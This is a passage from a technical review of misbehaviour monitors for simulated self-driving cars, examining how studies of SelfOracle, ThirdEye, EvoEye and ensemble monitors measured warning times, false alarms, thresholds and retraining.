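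Grewal and colleagues tested SelfOracle's variational autoencoder again in 2024, at the 1% setting and with DAVE-2 as the driver. Its average recall was 95% on the original severe conditions and 84% on a newer set of milder ones, in which rain, snow or fog appeared without the strong change in light. Both figures are far above the 55% that the first experiment reported for DAVE-2 at that setting, but the new test was easier. Grewal and colleagues looked for alarms in the last three seconds before a failure. At the first experiment's stated frame rate, those seconds fall entirely within its reaction period, when an alarm came too late to count. They also scored each window by its highest error, which makes an alarm more likely. The rerun confirms that the error is usually high just before a car leaves the road in bad weather. It isn't an independent replication, because Stocco and Tonella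 took part in both studies and the simulator was the same.

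## How many seconds of warning do the monitors give?

Stocco and Calzana claimed up to six seconds of warning for SelfOracle, and two later studies report results for one, two and three seconds. These figures do not measure the time between the first alarm and the crash.

### Window, lead time and delay

Suppose fog starts to thicken around a simulated car. Ten seconds later the reconstruction error crosses the threshold and the alarm comes on, and 20 seconds after that the car leaves the road. The lead time, from alarm to failure, is 20 seconds. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026), which tests whether models that interpret images can warn robots of danger, defines it as

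$$T_{\text{lead}} = t_{\text{unsafe}} - t_{\text{warning}}$$

The detection delay, from the change in the scene to the alarm, is ten seconds. Delay and lead time add up to the time between the change and the failure, so each second of delay shortens the warning by a second. But a short delay doesn't guarantee a useful lead time. If a child runs into the road one second before the impact, a monitor that reacts in a tenth of a second still gives only 0.9 seconds of warning. Some CARLA experiments report detection delays, which can't be compared directly with lead times.

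The Udacity studies don't measure how long before a failure the alarm came on. They only check whether an alarm was on during a window set a fixed time before each failure, so alarms that came on 20 seconds and six seconds ahead can count the same. The result for each failure is a yes or a no, and the number of seconds depends on where the researchers placed the window.

Even a true lead time depends on which alarm counts, because an alarm may start, stop for a minute and start again just before the crash. *Assessing Vision-Language Models* deals with part of this problem by treating a warning as actionable only if its lead time is long enough for the robot to react and stop, with a safety margin, but no longer than a fixed maximum. Without a maximum, a monitor whose alarm was always on would be credited with early warning of every failure. SelfOracle's scoring has a minimum, the reaction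 period, but no maximum.

### Where SelfOracle's six seconds come from

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, SelfOracle can predict 77% of misbehaviours, up to six seconds in advance, but these figures come from separate results. The 77% comes from the main experiment, where the window for alarms ended 50 frames before the failure. The six-second figure comes from a second analysis, in which Stocco and Calzana varied the gap between the window and the failure. At a gap of 60 frames, which they give as about six seconds, the monitor's AUC-PRC was still quite high.

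The paper doesn't report the share of failures that SelfOracle would have caught six seconds ahead at the threshold it used. AUC-PRC doesn't give that share because it covers all thresholds.

The conversion to seconds is also uncertain. At 10 frames per second, 60 frames last six seconds, and at 13 they last 4.6 seconds. If the test drives have high frame counts because the simulator saved images faster than stated, 60 frames lasted only about one second by our arithmetic.

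How prediction performance changes with time before the failure is more informative than the number of seconds of warning. Stocco and Calzana expected predictions to be harder the earlier they were made, but found almost no drop in performance.

If the reconstruction error rose because the car was starting to misbehave, for instance by drifting towards the verge or turning too late into a bend, the monitor's score should fall steeply as the window moves back in time. At 30 mph a car covers 80 metres in six seconds, so six seconds before leaving the road it would usually still be driving acceptably on an earlier stretch of track, where the error should be normal.

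Now suppose the error is high because it is raining hard. The weather in these tests rose and faded over 60 seconds, so it took about 30 seconds to go from lightest to heaviest. By our arithmetic, the rain six seconds before the crash would have differed from its level at the crash by at most a fifth of that range. The error would have been nearly as high, so moving the window would have made little difference.

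The flat curve fits the second account much better. Stocco and Calzana point to the gradual changes in weather and the fairly high degree of anomaly throughout the test drives. SelfOracle seems mainly to have flagged periods of bad weather in which a crash was likely sooner or later. That can be useful, because a car can slow down in bad weather without knowing where it would otherwise crash. But the six seconds mostly reflect how far back the researchers looked, and they might well have claimed ten if they had looked back ten seconds.

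### One second at a time

A better test would keep the weather constant during each drive, so that any change in the error before a failure had to come from something else. One set of recordings comes close. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) ran DAVE-2 through 30 laps in rain, fog or snow, setting each kind of weather to ten intensities from 10% to 100%. They left out the darkened sky that accompanied bad weather in the first experiment, and they also reused 21 laps from that experiment. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used both sets, calling the 30 new laps moderate and the 21 reused laps extreme.

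The 2024 study covers 265 failures in the Udacity simulator, all at a constant cruising speed of 30 mph. Many of them come from a third set of recordings, in which deliberately faulty driving models fail in sunshine. In the 2022 paper, weather caused about a third of the failures. If the same proportion holds in the 2024 study, we estimate that the two weather sets together contain only about 90 failures, so a difference of a few percentage points may be due to one or two crashes.

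For each failure, Grewal and colleagues checked for an alarm at one, two and three seconds beforehand. The windows are almost certainly separate, although the description of window sizes from one to three seconds suggests that each includes the shorter ones. The 2022 paper, whose procedure they followed, explicitly describes a one-second window that moves back from the failure. Recall also fell with distance at a fixed threshold, which could not happen if the longer windows included the shorter ones. They scored each window by its highest error, so an alarm in the last second would also count in the two-second and three-second windows.

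The table shows the recall of SelfOracle's variational autoencoder in both studies. The second column shows the false alarm rate in sunny conditions that the researchers accepted when they set the threshold.

| Weather | Study and tolerated rate | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 2022, 5% | 90% | 92% | 77% |
| Extreme | 2024, 1% | 100% | 96% | 89% |
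| Moderate | 2022, 5% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Moderate | 2024, 1% | 98% | 91% | 62% |

In extreme weather, the 2024 recall falls only from 100% in the last second before failure to 89% in the window two seconds earlier. The first experiment used the same conditions and its curve was flat, so we would expect a small drop. In moderate weather, recall falls from 98% to 62%, so by our calculation at least 36% of those failures had an alarm in the last second but none in the earlier window.

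The steeper fall suggests that the monitor does detect something about the approaching failure when the weather stays the same, most likely the car's position. The autoencoder learned from images taken in the middle of the road, and when a car is about to leave the road, its camera shows more verge and less asphalt. If the monitor is detecting this change, it is responding to a failure that has already begun, which would explain why so many alarms come late.

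The 2022 results for moderate weather support this reading. With the looser threshold, recall is still 93% at three seconds of warning. Rain or fog alone may raise the error above that threshold, setting off the alarm well before anything goes wrong. The error may cross the stricter threshold only when it rises further in the last second or two.

But the two studies differ in more than their thresholds. In extreme weather, recall was higher in 2024 despite a stricter threshold, so the threshold can't explain the increase. The earlier study used a fixed window of 15 frames, and Grewal and colleagues note that switching to each simulation's real frame rate changed the scores of the existing monitors. The number of frames counted as a second appears to affect the results about as much as the choice of threshold.

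In 2022, Stocco and colleagues also tried scoring each window by its average error, which is closer to how SelfOracle originally worked. This lowered recall at three seconds from 93% to 72% in moderate weather.

### Braking within 40 metres

At 30 mph, a car travels about 40 metres during a three-second warning. Britain's Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 23 metres at that speed, 9 metres while the driver reacts and 14 metres while the car brakes. By these figures, a three-second warning would leave about 17 metres to spare.

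The lead time needed to stop before the point of failure is the reaction time plus the braking distance divided by the speed:

$$T_{\text{required}} = t_{\text{reaction}} + \frac{d_{\text{braking}}}{v}$$

The Highway Code's 9 metres imply a reaction time of 0.67 seconds, which is quick. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) uses 1.5 seconds as the average driver's reaction time. The next table compares both times with a system that brakes instantly. The Code tells drivers to expect at least double the stopping distance on wet roads. We have doubled only the braking distance, since rain doesn't slow the driver's reactions.

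| Reaction time | Dry road: distance and lead time needed | Wet road: distance and lead time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (instant automatic braking) | 14 m, 1.0 s | 28 m, 2.1 s |
| 0.67 s (Highway Code) | 23 m, 1.7 s | 37 m, 2.8 s |
| 1.5 s | 34 m, 2.5 s | 48 m, 3.6 s |

By this calculation, three full seconds are enough to stop in every case except the slower driver on a wet road. But an alarm in the three-second window may give less warning than that. The 2022 paper describes a monitor that collects a window of frames before comparing its score with the threshold. If the window runs from three seconds to two seconds before the failure, the alarm sounds when two seconds, or 27 metres, remain. On a dry road, that is enough for instant braking or a quick driver, but not for the driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react. On a wet road, it is slightly too little even for instant braking.

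An alarm in the last second usually comes too late to stop the car. With half a second left, instant braking on a dry road would only slow it from 30 mph to about 22 mph before the point of failure (our arithmetic).

The wet-road column matters because the failures in these two sets happened mostly in simulated rain, snow and fog. Stocco and Calzana mention no change in tyre grip when they describe these effects, so a simulated car may brake as well in heavy rain as in dry weather, which a real car can't do.

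A person supervising a self-driving car may also need longer than 1.5 seconds to react. An ordinary driver already has both hands on the wheel and knows what the car is doing, but a supervisor has to notice the alarm, look up, work out what is wrong and take the controls. On a dry road, a three-second lead time leaves just under two seconds for this before braking has to start. The braking term in the formula grows in proportion to speed, so at 60 mph a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time needs about 3.6 seconds even on a dry road.

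On the other hand, a car about to run wide at a bend doesn't always have to stop. Slowing down or steering back may be enough, and either can take less distance. The estimate in the table is therefore cautious for cars leaving the road and more realistic for cars heading straight at an obstacle.

Grewal and colleagues state that three seconds is enough to avoid failures at 30 mph, citing earlier work in the same simulator. The 2022 paper cites that work too, along with studies of seat belts that tighten automatically before a crash, for which half a second to three seconds is enough. These seat belts protect passengers in a crash but don't prevent it, so the studies don't show how long a driver needs to take over. *EvoEye*, the self-improving monitor from 2026, nevertheless bases its three-second prediction horizon on the ThirdEye paper, a seat-belt study and a review of collision-avoidance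 technology.

A fixed number of seconds is a crude criterion, because the warning time needed depends on the speed, the road and the obstacle. *Dual Stress* (2026), a study of safety monitoring for vehicle navigation, calculates a deadline for each collision, which is the last moment at which braking could still prevent it. An alarm counts as actionable only if it comes at least a tenth of a second before that deadline. The study excludes collisions that braking could not have prevented even at the start of the scenario, since no alarm could have helped. Researchers could apply a similar rule to the Udacity recordings, although for a car leaving the road they would also need to allow for steering.

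### When does the first alarm come?

None of the three Udacity studies publishes the distribution of first-alarm times, which would show how many failures came with five seconds of warning, two seconds or almost none. Recall in separate windows doesn't show this. If recall is 62% at three seconds, those alarms could have started half a minute earlier or just then, and some of the other 38% of failures could have had an earlier alarm that had stopped by then. SelfOracle's recordings are public, so anyone could calculate the distribution from them.

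Some recent work on other kinds of monitor does report lead times. The forward-collision study from 2025 gives an average of 2.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and at least 1.8 seconds in 95% of dangerous situations. The 95% figure is more useful than the average because crashes are most likely when there is the least warning. It is also less reassuring than the paper suggests, because a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have only 0.3 seconds left. At 30 mph on a dry road, a driver has to start braking about 1.0 second before they would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle (our arithmetic). A driver closing slowly on a moving car would need less time.

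*EvoEye* comes closest to answering the question for an autoencoder. It plots lead times for several monitors watching Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in CARLA. One of them is an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle, but it reconstructs the messages that Apollo's modules send one another instead of camera images. These are the results at an unprotected intersection, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate:

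| Monitor | Median lead time | Collisions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 3.7 s | 82 of 99 |
| EvoEye's own monitor, before any self-improvement | 2.8 s | 98 of 99 |
| Time to collision, a rule based on distance and speed | 1.1 s | 99 of 99 |

The autoencoder has the longest median lead time, but this is weak evidence that it predicted the collisions. *EvoEye* counts a collision as detected if the monitor raised an alarm on any frame of the drive, even one long before there was any danger. The autoencoder was also no better than chance at scoring drives that ended in a collision above those that didn't (AUC-ROC 0.51).

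Chance alarms can produce long lead times. Apollo's messages arrive 20 times a second in this experiment. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 5% of frames would raise about one a second, so its first alarm would usually come within the first few seconds of the drive, and its lead time would be nearly as long as the drive (our arithmetic). Real false alarms come in clusters, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. *EvoEye* warns that a longer lead time isn't necessarily better, because very early alarms may come before the risk is evident.

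On a simulated highway, EvoEye's monitor detected all 25 collisions, with a median lead time of 4.2 seconds. However, it was trained to recognise collisions within the next three seconds, and the study labels every earlier frame as safe. At least half of the warnings therefore began on frames where an alarm counts as false under the study's labels.

Measured lead times also depend on how early an alarm can come and still count. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives a risk score from the internal signals of driving models. A longer alert window raised the measured lead time from 0.376 to 0.984 seconds, but the risk score was the same, so a driver would have had no more warning.

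## How often do they alarm when no failure follows?

SelfOracle's variational autoencoder raised false alarms in 4.6% of sunny windows when Stocco and Calzana set its threshold for a 5% rate, and in 0.2% when they set it for 1%. In bad weather the rates were 11.9% and 5.2%. An hour of driving contains about 1,200 three-second windows, so even a small percentage can mean many false alarms. The table shows the hourly rates we calculated from these percentages.

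| | 5% setting | 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny windows with a false alarm | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| The same, per hour | 55 | 2 |
| Bad-weather windows with a false alarm | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| The same, per hour | 143 | 62 |
| False alarms counted in bad weather | 1,027 | 619 |
| Correct alarms in bad weather | 405 | 294 |
| Precision in bad weather | 28% | 32% |

At the looser setting, a driver in perfect sunshine would get a false alarm about every 65 seconds. The stricter setting gives far fewer false alarms in sunshine, but it misses 44% of the failures and still gives two false alarms for every correct one in bad weather.

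### Alarms that stayed on

The hourly rates for bad weather need correcting because Stocco and Calzana did not count repeated false alarms. They assumed that one alarm would start a recovery procedure and further alarms during the recovery would have no effect. So when several failure-free windows in a row set off the alarm, they kept one and dropped the rest, which also reduced the total number of windows.

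Their results for the convolutional autoencoder show how many windows they dropped. This autoencoder raised no alarms at the 1% setting, so they had no repeats to remove, and its row includes all 16,242 failure-free windows, about 13.5 hours of driving. The variational autoencoder's row at the 5% setting includes only 8,649. Over the full 13.5 hours, its 1,027 false alarms come to about 76 an hour instead of 143, and the 619 at the stricter setting come to about 46 (our arithmetic).

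If the 7,593 missing windows were all repeats, there were fewer separate alarms, but the alarm was on during 53% of failure-free driving in bad weather at the 5% setting and 31% at the 1% setting. An average false alarm would have lasted about 25 seconds, which fits weather that built up and faded over 60 seconds. The monitor would have given long warnings about rain, fog or darkness that the car got through.

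A 53% false positive rate would also make the 77% recall less impressive, because an alarm that was on at random 53% of the time would catch about 53% of the failures. The 53% is uncertain, though, because it conflicts with another published figure. A monitor with 77% recall and a 53% false positive rate can have an AUC-ROC of at most 0.88, but Stocco and Calzana report 0.924. Either they also left out repeats when they calculated the AUC-ROC, or some of the missing windows were not alarms.

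Some of the false alarms may have been useful. If an alarm comes on 12 seconds before a crash and stays on, the scoring counts it as false in the earlier window and correct in the later one. Stocco and Calzana attribute the higher false alarm rate in bad weather to mild conditions that differed from the training images but often weren't bad enough to make the car fail.

The sunny rates have a different weakness, in that they come from little driving. The nine sunny drives produced 122,432 images, enough for about 4,080 windows of 30 frames, or 3.4 hours. A rate of 0.2% is about eight false alarms, so the true rate could easily be half or double that (our arithmetic). The paper also mentions 23,728 normal windows in nominal driving, which is too many for 30-frame windows that don't overlap. The frame counts are also consistent with the simulator saving images about five times as fast during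 the tests as during training. If it did, each window lasted about 0.6 seconds and every hourly rate here should be five times higher.

### A rate per frame is not a rate per window

The 5% and 1% settings refer to single frames, and a window has 30 of them. If one frame over the threshold were enough to set off the alarm, and the frames were independent, the share of sunny windows with a false alarm at the 5% setting would be

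$$1-(1-0.05)^{30}\approx 0.79$$

or 79%, and at the 1% setting it would be 26%. The measured rates are far lower.

Part of the reason is that neighbouring frames look alike, so frames with high errors cluster in a few windows. But clustering alone can't push the window rate below the frame rate, because if 1% of frames exceed the threshold, at least 1% of windows must contain such a frame. The measured window rate of 0.2% therefore suggests that averaging over frames removed most of the peaks.

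The paper is ambiguous about how SelfOracle scores a window. It says that SelfOracle triggers an alarm when the score for an image exceeds the threshold, which implies that a single frame can trigger an alarm for the whole window. The measured false-alarm rates fit better with one averaged score per window, and Stocco and Tonella describe that rule in their later study, which follows the same setup. The measured rate was close to the chosen rate when that was set to 5%, but only a fifth of it when set to 1%.

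### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

Precision depends on how often the car fails as well as on the monitor. If a share *π* of windows precede a failure, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

In Stocco and Calzana's bad-weather results, *π* was about 6% at the 5% setting, or about 3% with the dropped windows included. By our calculation, the cars crashed or left the road about once every 90 seconds, which is far too often for a car on real roads.

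Results across the three driving models show how rarer failures lower precision. SelfOracle had its highest recall (81%) and lowest false positive rate (9.6%) on Chauffeur, but its precision there was only 20%, compared with 33% on DAVE-2 and 32% on Epoch. Chauffeur failed less often, so there were fewer correct alarms relative to false ones.

The next table extends the calculation to cars that fail less often. It combines the recall measured in bad weather with the false positive rate measured in sunshine, a pairing that favours the monitor.

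| One failure every | True alarms at the 5% setting | True alarms at the 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1 in 73 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 hours | 1 in 720 | 1 in 44 |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 4,300 |

We assume one failure in 1,000 hours, which is a poor record for a car. At 30 mph, it means leaving the road or hitting something every 30,000 miles. Over those 1,000 hours, the stricter setting would produce about 2,400 false alarms and have a 56% chance of catching the failure. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 1,800 hours, or one in two million windows. Tightening the threshold further is unlikely to achieve this, because Stocco and Calzana found that SelfOracle's recall came close to zero along with its false positive rate at settings below 1%.

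A car that almost never fails in sunshine might fail once an hour in a storm, so an alarm in a storm deserves more attention. But the monitor also raises more false alarms in storms. We estimated 46 an hour for bad weather at the 1% setting. With one failure an hour, about one alarm in 83 would be true.

How much false alarms matter depends on what each alarm does. Thousands of them would be intolerable if each one handed control to a passenger, but might be acceptable if each one slowed the car by a few miles an hour. In 2020, Stocco and Calzana described false alarms as uncomfortable for the driver rather than dangerous. Stocco and Tonella later warned that they could also be unsafe.

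### Why did precision rise to 72% in a later study?

When Grewal and colleagues retested SelfOracle in 2024, its precision was 72% in extreme weather, 44% in moderate weather and 65% for faulty driving models in sunshine. The original results were 28% and 32%. Most of the difference probably comes from where the researchers counted false alarms.

The 2024 paper gives two incompatible accounts of where its false positives come from. Its methods section says they come from nominal runs, in which a sound model drives in sunshine, but its results section says that precision was measured in anomalous conditions. The methods section's account fits the published figures better. By our arithmetic, the precision and recall for extreme weather imply about 0.37 false alarms per failure, whether the window lies one, two or three seconds before the failure. The recordings come from the first experiment,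 where SelfOracle raised 0.93 false alarms per DAVE-2 failure in bad weather at the same 1% setting, even after the researchers had removed the repeats. Grewal and colleagues scored each window by its highest error and mention no removal of repeats, so if their false alarms had come from the bad weather itself, there should have been far more than 0.37 per failure.

If the false alarms came from sunny runs, precision depends heavily on how long those runs were. If Grewal and colleagues had driven twice as far in sunshine with the same monitor, they would have had twice as many false alarms and the same number of correct ones. In extreme weather, precision in the last second before failure would then have dropped from 73% to about 57%. The lower precision in moderate weather also wouldn't show that mild rain causes more false alarms, because the calculation would have included no false alarms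 from mild rain.

| Study and test | Setting | Where false alarms were counted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and Calzana, bad weather | 5% | Bad weather | 77% | 28% |
| Stocco and Calzana, bad weather | 1% | Bad weather | 56% | 32% |
| Stocco and Tonella, rain | 5% | Sunshine | 66% | 60% |
| Grewal and colleagues, extreme weather | 1% | Sunshine (probably) | 95% | 72% |
| Grewal and colleagues, moderate weather | 1% | Sunshine (probably) | 84% | 44% |
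| Grewal and colleagues, faulty models | 1% | Sunshine (probably) | 57% | 65% |

The studies also set their thresholds differently. Grewal and colleagues fitted the Gamma curve to the highest score in each window, so their 1% is a rate per window. Their windows last one second, which would mean about 36 false alarms an hour in sunshine if the fit is accurate (our arithmetic), compared with about two at the first experiment's 1% setting. A monitor with 72% precision in one study can therefore raise many more false alarms per hour than one with 32% precision in another.

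The same caution applies to the 2024 study's best monitor, which compares the steering commands of 50 separately trained driving models and raises an alarm when they disagree. In extreme weather, at a setting of 0.1%, it caught every failure with 100% precision, better than SelfOracle on the same data. But the study used only one sunny simulation for each of its three sets of failures, and even an hour without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to three an hour.

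Grewal and colleagues also rank monitors by F3, a score that gives recall nine times the weight of precision, because they consider a missed failure much worse than a false alarm. This is sensible for a single event, but the score hardly penalises a monitor for false alarms that may outnumber the failures by thousands to one.

### Retraining on the false alarms

Stocco and Tonella traced the false alarms in sunshine to an imbalance in the training images. An autoencoder that minimises its average error learns common scenes well and rare ones poorly, so it may reconstruct an unusual stretch of road badly even though the car handles it well. In a 2020 workshop paper, they proposed training the monitor on its own mistakes, and they extended this approach in 2021. Images gathered on the road have no steering labels, so they can train the autoencoder but not the driving model.

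The difficulty is to recognise a false alarm without a person checking it. Stocco and Tonella compare each alarm with the quality of the driving, which they measure in two ways:

- **Lateral deviation** is the car's distance from the centre of the road. They treat driving as good if the car stays within 1.5 metres on Lake and Mountain, or 0.5 metres on the narrower Jungle track.
- **Predictive uncertainty** is the spread of the steering angles when the driving model processes the same image 128 times, with different neurons switched off at random each time. A small spread suggests that the model is sure of its answer.

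If the reconstruction error is high but the driving looks good, the system stores the image as a likely false positive and uses it for retraining. The 2020 method copied these images and discarded many of the well-rebuilt ones. The 2021 method keeps the dataset as it is and gives each image *x*<sub>i</sub> a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> based on its reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L}_w=\sum_i w_i\,d(x_i,x'_i)$$

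Badly rebuilt images therefore have more influence on the next round of training, which lasts up to 50 passes through the data.

The table gives the averages over the three tracks when the images were selected by lateral deviation. The frame counts come from sunny drives. Precision and recall come from the test in rain, with the alarm due in the three seconds before failure.

| Code size and training loss | False-alarm frames: before / copying / weighting | Precision: before / weighting | Recall: before / weighting |
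|---|---|---|---|
| 2, squared error | 156 / 67 / 60 | 60% / 85% | 66% / 72% |
| 8, squared error | 162 / 20 / 6 | 68% / 80% | 83% / 95% |
| 16, squared error | 154 / 16 / 8 | 70% / 81% | 88% / 95% |
| 16, variational | 149 / 9 / 3 | 70% / 90% | 73% / 91% |

Weighting removed at least 95% of the false-alarm frames for autoencoders with a 16-number code. Those with a two-number code improved much less, presumably because two numbers are too few to encode the rare scenes. Weighting removed more false alarms than copying did, but it wasn't always better at predicting failures. With 16 numbers and squared error, copying had a precision of 85% and weighting had 81%.

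The size of the drop in false alarms depends largely on the threshold. Stocco and Tonella counted false alarms after retraining with the threshold they had set before it, but their design calls for a new threshold after each update. If the new threshold were also the 95th percentile of the errors on sunny frames, about 5% of those frames would still exceed it, and the benefit of retraining would be a lower threshold and more detected failures. Engineers who want fewer false alarms have to keep the old threshold or choose a higher percentile.

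There was also no control in which the autoencoder trained for the same extra time without weights or copies. Extra training on a sunny track would probably reduce the errors somewhat by itself. The rise in recall is also uncertain. From the percentages for Jungle, we infer a total of 22 failures before retraining and 25 afterwards, so the two figures probably come from different drives, and a single failure changes recall by four or five percentage points.

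Stocco and Tonella collected all their false alarms in sunny conditions on the training tracks. Every alarm there was false by definition, and the two driving-quality checks recognised 91% and 92% of them as false. The checks would be much less reliable in bad weather. A car that is about to run off a bend may still be in the middle of the road five seconds earlier, when a good monitor should already be warning of the failure. A check based on lateral deviation would classify that warning as a false alarm, and the autoencoder would then be trained to ignore the scene.

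Stocco and Tonella recognise a version of this danger. If the car happens to cope with an abnormal scene, the retrained monitor may become less sensitive to similar scenes in which the car fails. They report that this did not happen in their experiments, but say the link between the driving model and its monitor needs further study.

Retraining can also make the autoencoder worse at rebuilding images it used to rebuild well, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Copying images caused more of it than weighting did. In one example from the Lake track, copying led to false alarms on a run of about 200 frames that had been rebuilt well before. Weighting still changed the error on well-rebuilt frames by about 40 on average, against alarm thresholds of 253 to 326, when the autoencoder compressed images to 16 numbers and used squared error. The monitor therefore needs new tests after every update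 before it is used again. Frequent updates also take a lot of computing power, so someone has to decide how often to retrain.

### Thresholds that move after deployment

Adjusting the threshold alone is cheaper than retraining the network. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (November 2026) does this for robot arms, using the outcome of each completed task. If *M* is the highest risk score during a successful run, the threshold *τ* changes by

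$$\tau\leftarrow\tau+\eta\left(\mathbf{1}[M>\tau]-\alpha\right)$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. The study uses a target false alarm rate *α* of 10% and a step *η* of 0.05. A false alarm therefore raises the threshold by 0.045, and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. The changes balance when one successful run in ten has an alarm.

The threshold does not change after a failed run, because an alarm in a failed run is correct. In one set of simulated tasks, the monitor using this rule raised false alarms in 8.2% of successful runs and caught 94% of failures. When the researchers updated the threshold after every run, correct alarms raised it too. False alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures.

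Across the simulated test suites, the overall false alarm rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9%, even though lighting, objects and camera positions changed without notice. It rose to between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together. Failures were common under those conditions, which left fewer successful runs to learn from. Driving in heavy rain at night might cause the same problem.

A moving threshold only trades false alarms for missed failures, and can't make a monitor better at distinguishing dangerous runs from safe ones. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* therefore also refits the last layer of its network after each run, using both failures and successes. On 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, this raised the chance that a failed run scored higher than a successful one from 54% to 66% after a change of task or control software. On the original task, with nothing changed,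 the updated monitor ranked runs slightly worse than the fixed one (56% versus 62%).

None of these studies has tried the rule on a car with an autoencoder, and driving would pose two problems. The rule requires knowing how each run would have ended, but if an alarm makes the car stop, nobody learns whether it would have crashed. Its target is also far too loose for rare failures. With one-hour drives, a false alarm in one drive out of ten and one failure every 1,000 hours, there would be 100 false alarms for each failure. At SelfOracle's 56% recall, about one alarm in 180 would be true (our arithmetic). A target of one false alarm in 1,000 drives would make the numbers of true and false alarms more similar, but with the same step size, the study's mathematical guarantee would only keep the rate within one in 1,000 of that target after about 21,000 successful drives.

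## Does high reconstruction error mean danger or only unfamiliar scenery?

Reconstruction error depends on how unfamiliar a scene looks. Danger also depends on how well the driving model copes with that scene, and the autoencoder has no information about that. This gives four cases:

| | The driving model copes | The driving model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | No alarm, correctly | No alarm, so a missed failure |
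| Unfamiliar scene | False alarm | Alarm, correctly |

Even an autoencoder that recognised unfamiliar scenes perfectly would sometimes be wrong about danger. It would raise an alarm in unfamiliar drizzle that the car drives through safely, and it would raise no alarm when a badly trained driving model missed a bend in familiar sunshine.

Better training of the autoencoder can't remove these errors. Suppose two driving models receive the same image, and one can handle the scene but the other can't. A monitor that receives only the image gives both cars the same score, so it must be wrong about one of them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the same point about image classifiers. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer:

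$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x \mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect monitor raises an alarm exactly when the model's answer *f*(*x*) differs from the true answer Ω(*x*). Which images should trigger an alarm therefore depends on the model, whereas which images are familiar depends only on the training data.

Guérin and colleagues measured how well novelty predicts a network's errors by simulating a flawless novelty detector, which was possible because they knew which images were new. They tested it with two networks on 27 collections of unfamiliar images. The easiest collections for the detector showed objects that the network had no category for, so the network was wrong about all of them. Even on these collections, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the experiments, because those errors were on familiar images. When the new images were altered versions of familiar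 ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network classified correctly.

They also found no obvious point at which an image becomes unfamiliar. As they brightened a set of photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These percentages don't apply to driving, because a car can recover from a bad steering command, while a classifier has only one chance to label each photograph. Both kinds of error still apply to driving.

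### Do the two networks struggle together?

The usual argument for the autoencoder is that it was trained on the same images as the driving model, so an image unlike any of them should be hard for both networks. A high reconstruction error should therefore be a fair sign that the steering is unreliable. Stocco and Calzana chose this approach partly because it works with any driving model and requires no changes to it.

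The paper's own results show the limits of this defence, because sharing a training set with the autoencoder evidently doesn't determine where a driving model fails. DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur were all trained on the same images, but Epoch had almost four times as many failures per safe window as Chauffeur in the same kinds of weather (our arithmetic). Reconstruction and steering also depend on different parts of the image. A change in the colour of the sky adds as much to the reconstruction error as an equal change in the road, but it need not affect the steering.

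The defence also doesn't cover familiar scenes. If someone labels the training images with the wrong steering angles, the driving model learns to steer badly. The autoencoder doesn't use the labels, so the errors don't affect what it learns.

### Faulty drivers in sunshine

Stocco and colleagues tested this case in the 2022 ThirdEye study. They took faulty versions of DAVE-2, called mutants, from DeepCrime. This tool plants realistic mistakes in a network's training, such as wrong labels or a poorly chosen learning rate. They ran the mutants in the Udacity simulator in sunshine, discarded those that failed all the time, and kept 20 one-lap drives. These drives produced about 230 failures, or 11 to 12 per lap (our arithmetic), so even the remaining mutants drove very badly.

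Grewal and colleagues reused these drives in 2024 to compare the autoencoder with several monitors based on the driving model. The table shows the share of failures each monitor flagged one, two and three seconds beforehand, along with its precision averaged over the three windows.

| Monitor | Tolerated false alarm rate | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1% | 82% | 49% | 41% | 65% |
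| Ensemble of 5 models | 0.1% | 100% | 96% | 81% | 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 models | 0.1% | 100% | 97% | 81% | 98% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 1% | 100% | 98% | 88% | 63% |
| ThirdEye (attention maps) | 5% | 99% | 97% | 91% | 43% |

The autoencoder does much worse than the others, but 82% is surprisingly high for a monitor with no information about the fault. As in moderate weather, the view probably becomes less familiar as the car nears the edge of the road. The autoencoder then detects the result of the bad steering, usually too late to stop the car.

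In one of the 2022 examples, a mutant approaches a right-hand bend in sunshine, fails to turn and drives straight off the road. The camera records a familiar road in familiar light until the car leaves the track, and the reconstruction error crosses the threshold only after that.

The result also depends on how the researchers score each window. In 2022, Stocco and colleagues set a threshold that should raise an alarm on about 5% of windows in safe, sunny driving. When they scored each window by its highest error, the autoencoder caught 97%, 70% and 54% of the mutants' failures one, two and three seconds ahead. When they used the average error instead, it caught 59%, 9% and 3%. Three seconds before a failure, the average error was therefore no more likely to set off an alarm than during uneventful driving.

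### Asking several drivers

An ensemble is a group of driving models with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. All of them process each camera frame, and the monitor measures how much their steering angles *f*<sub>n</sub>(*x*) vary around the average *f̄*(*x*):

$$u(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(f_n(x)-\bar f(x)\right)^2$$

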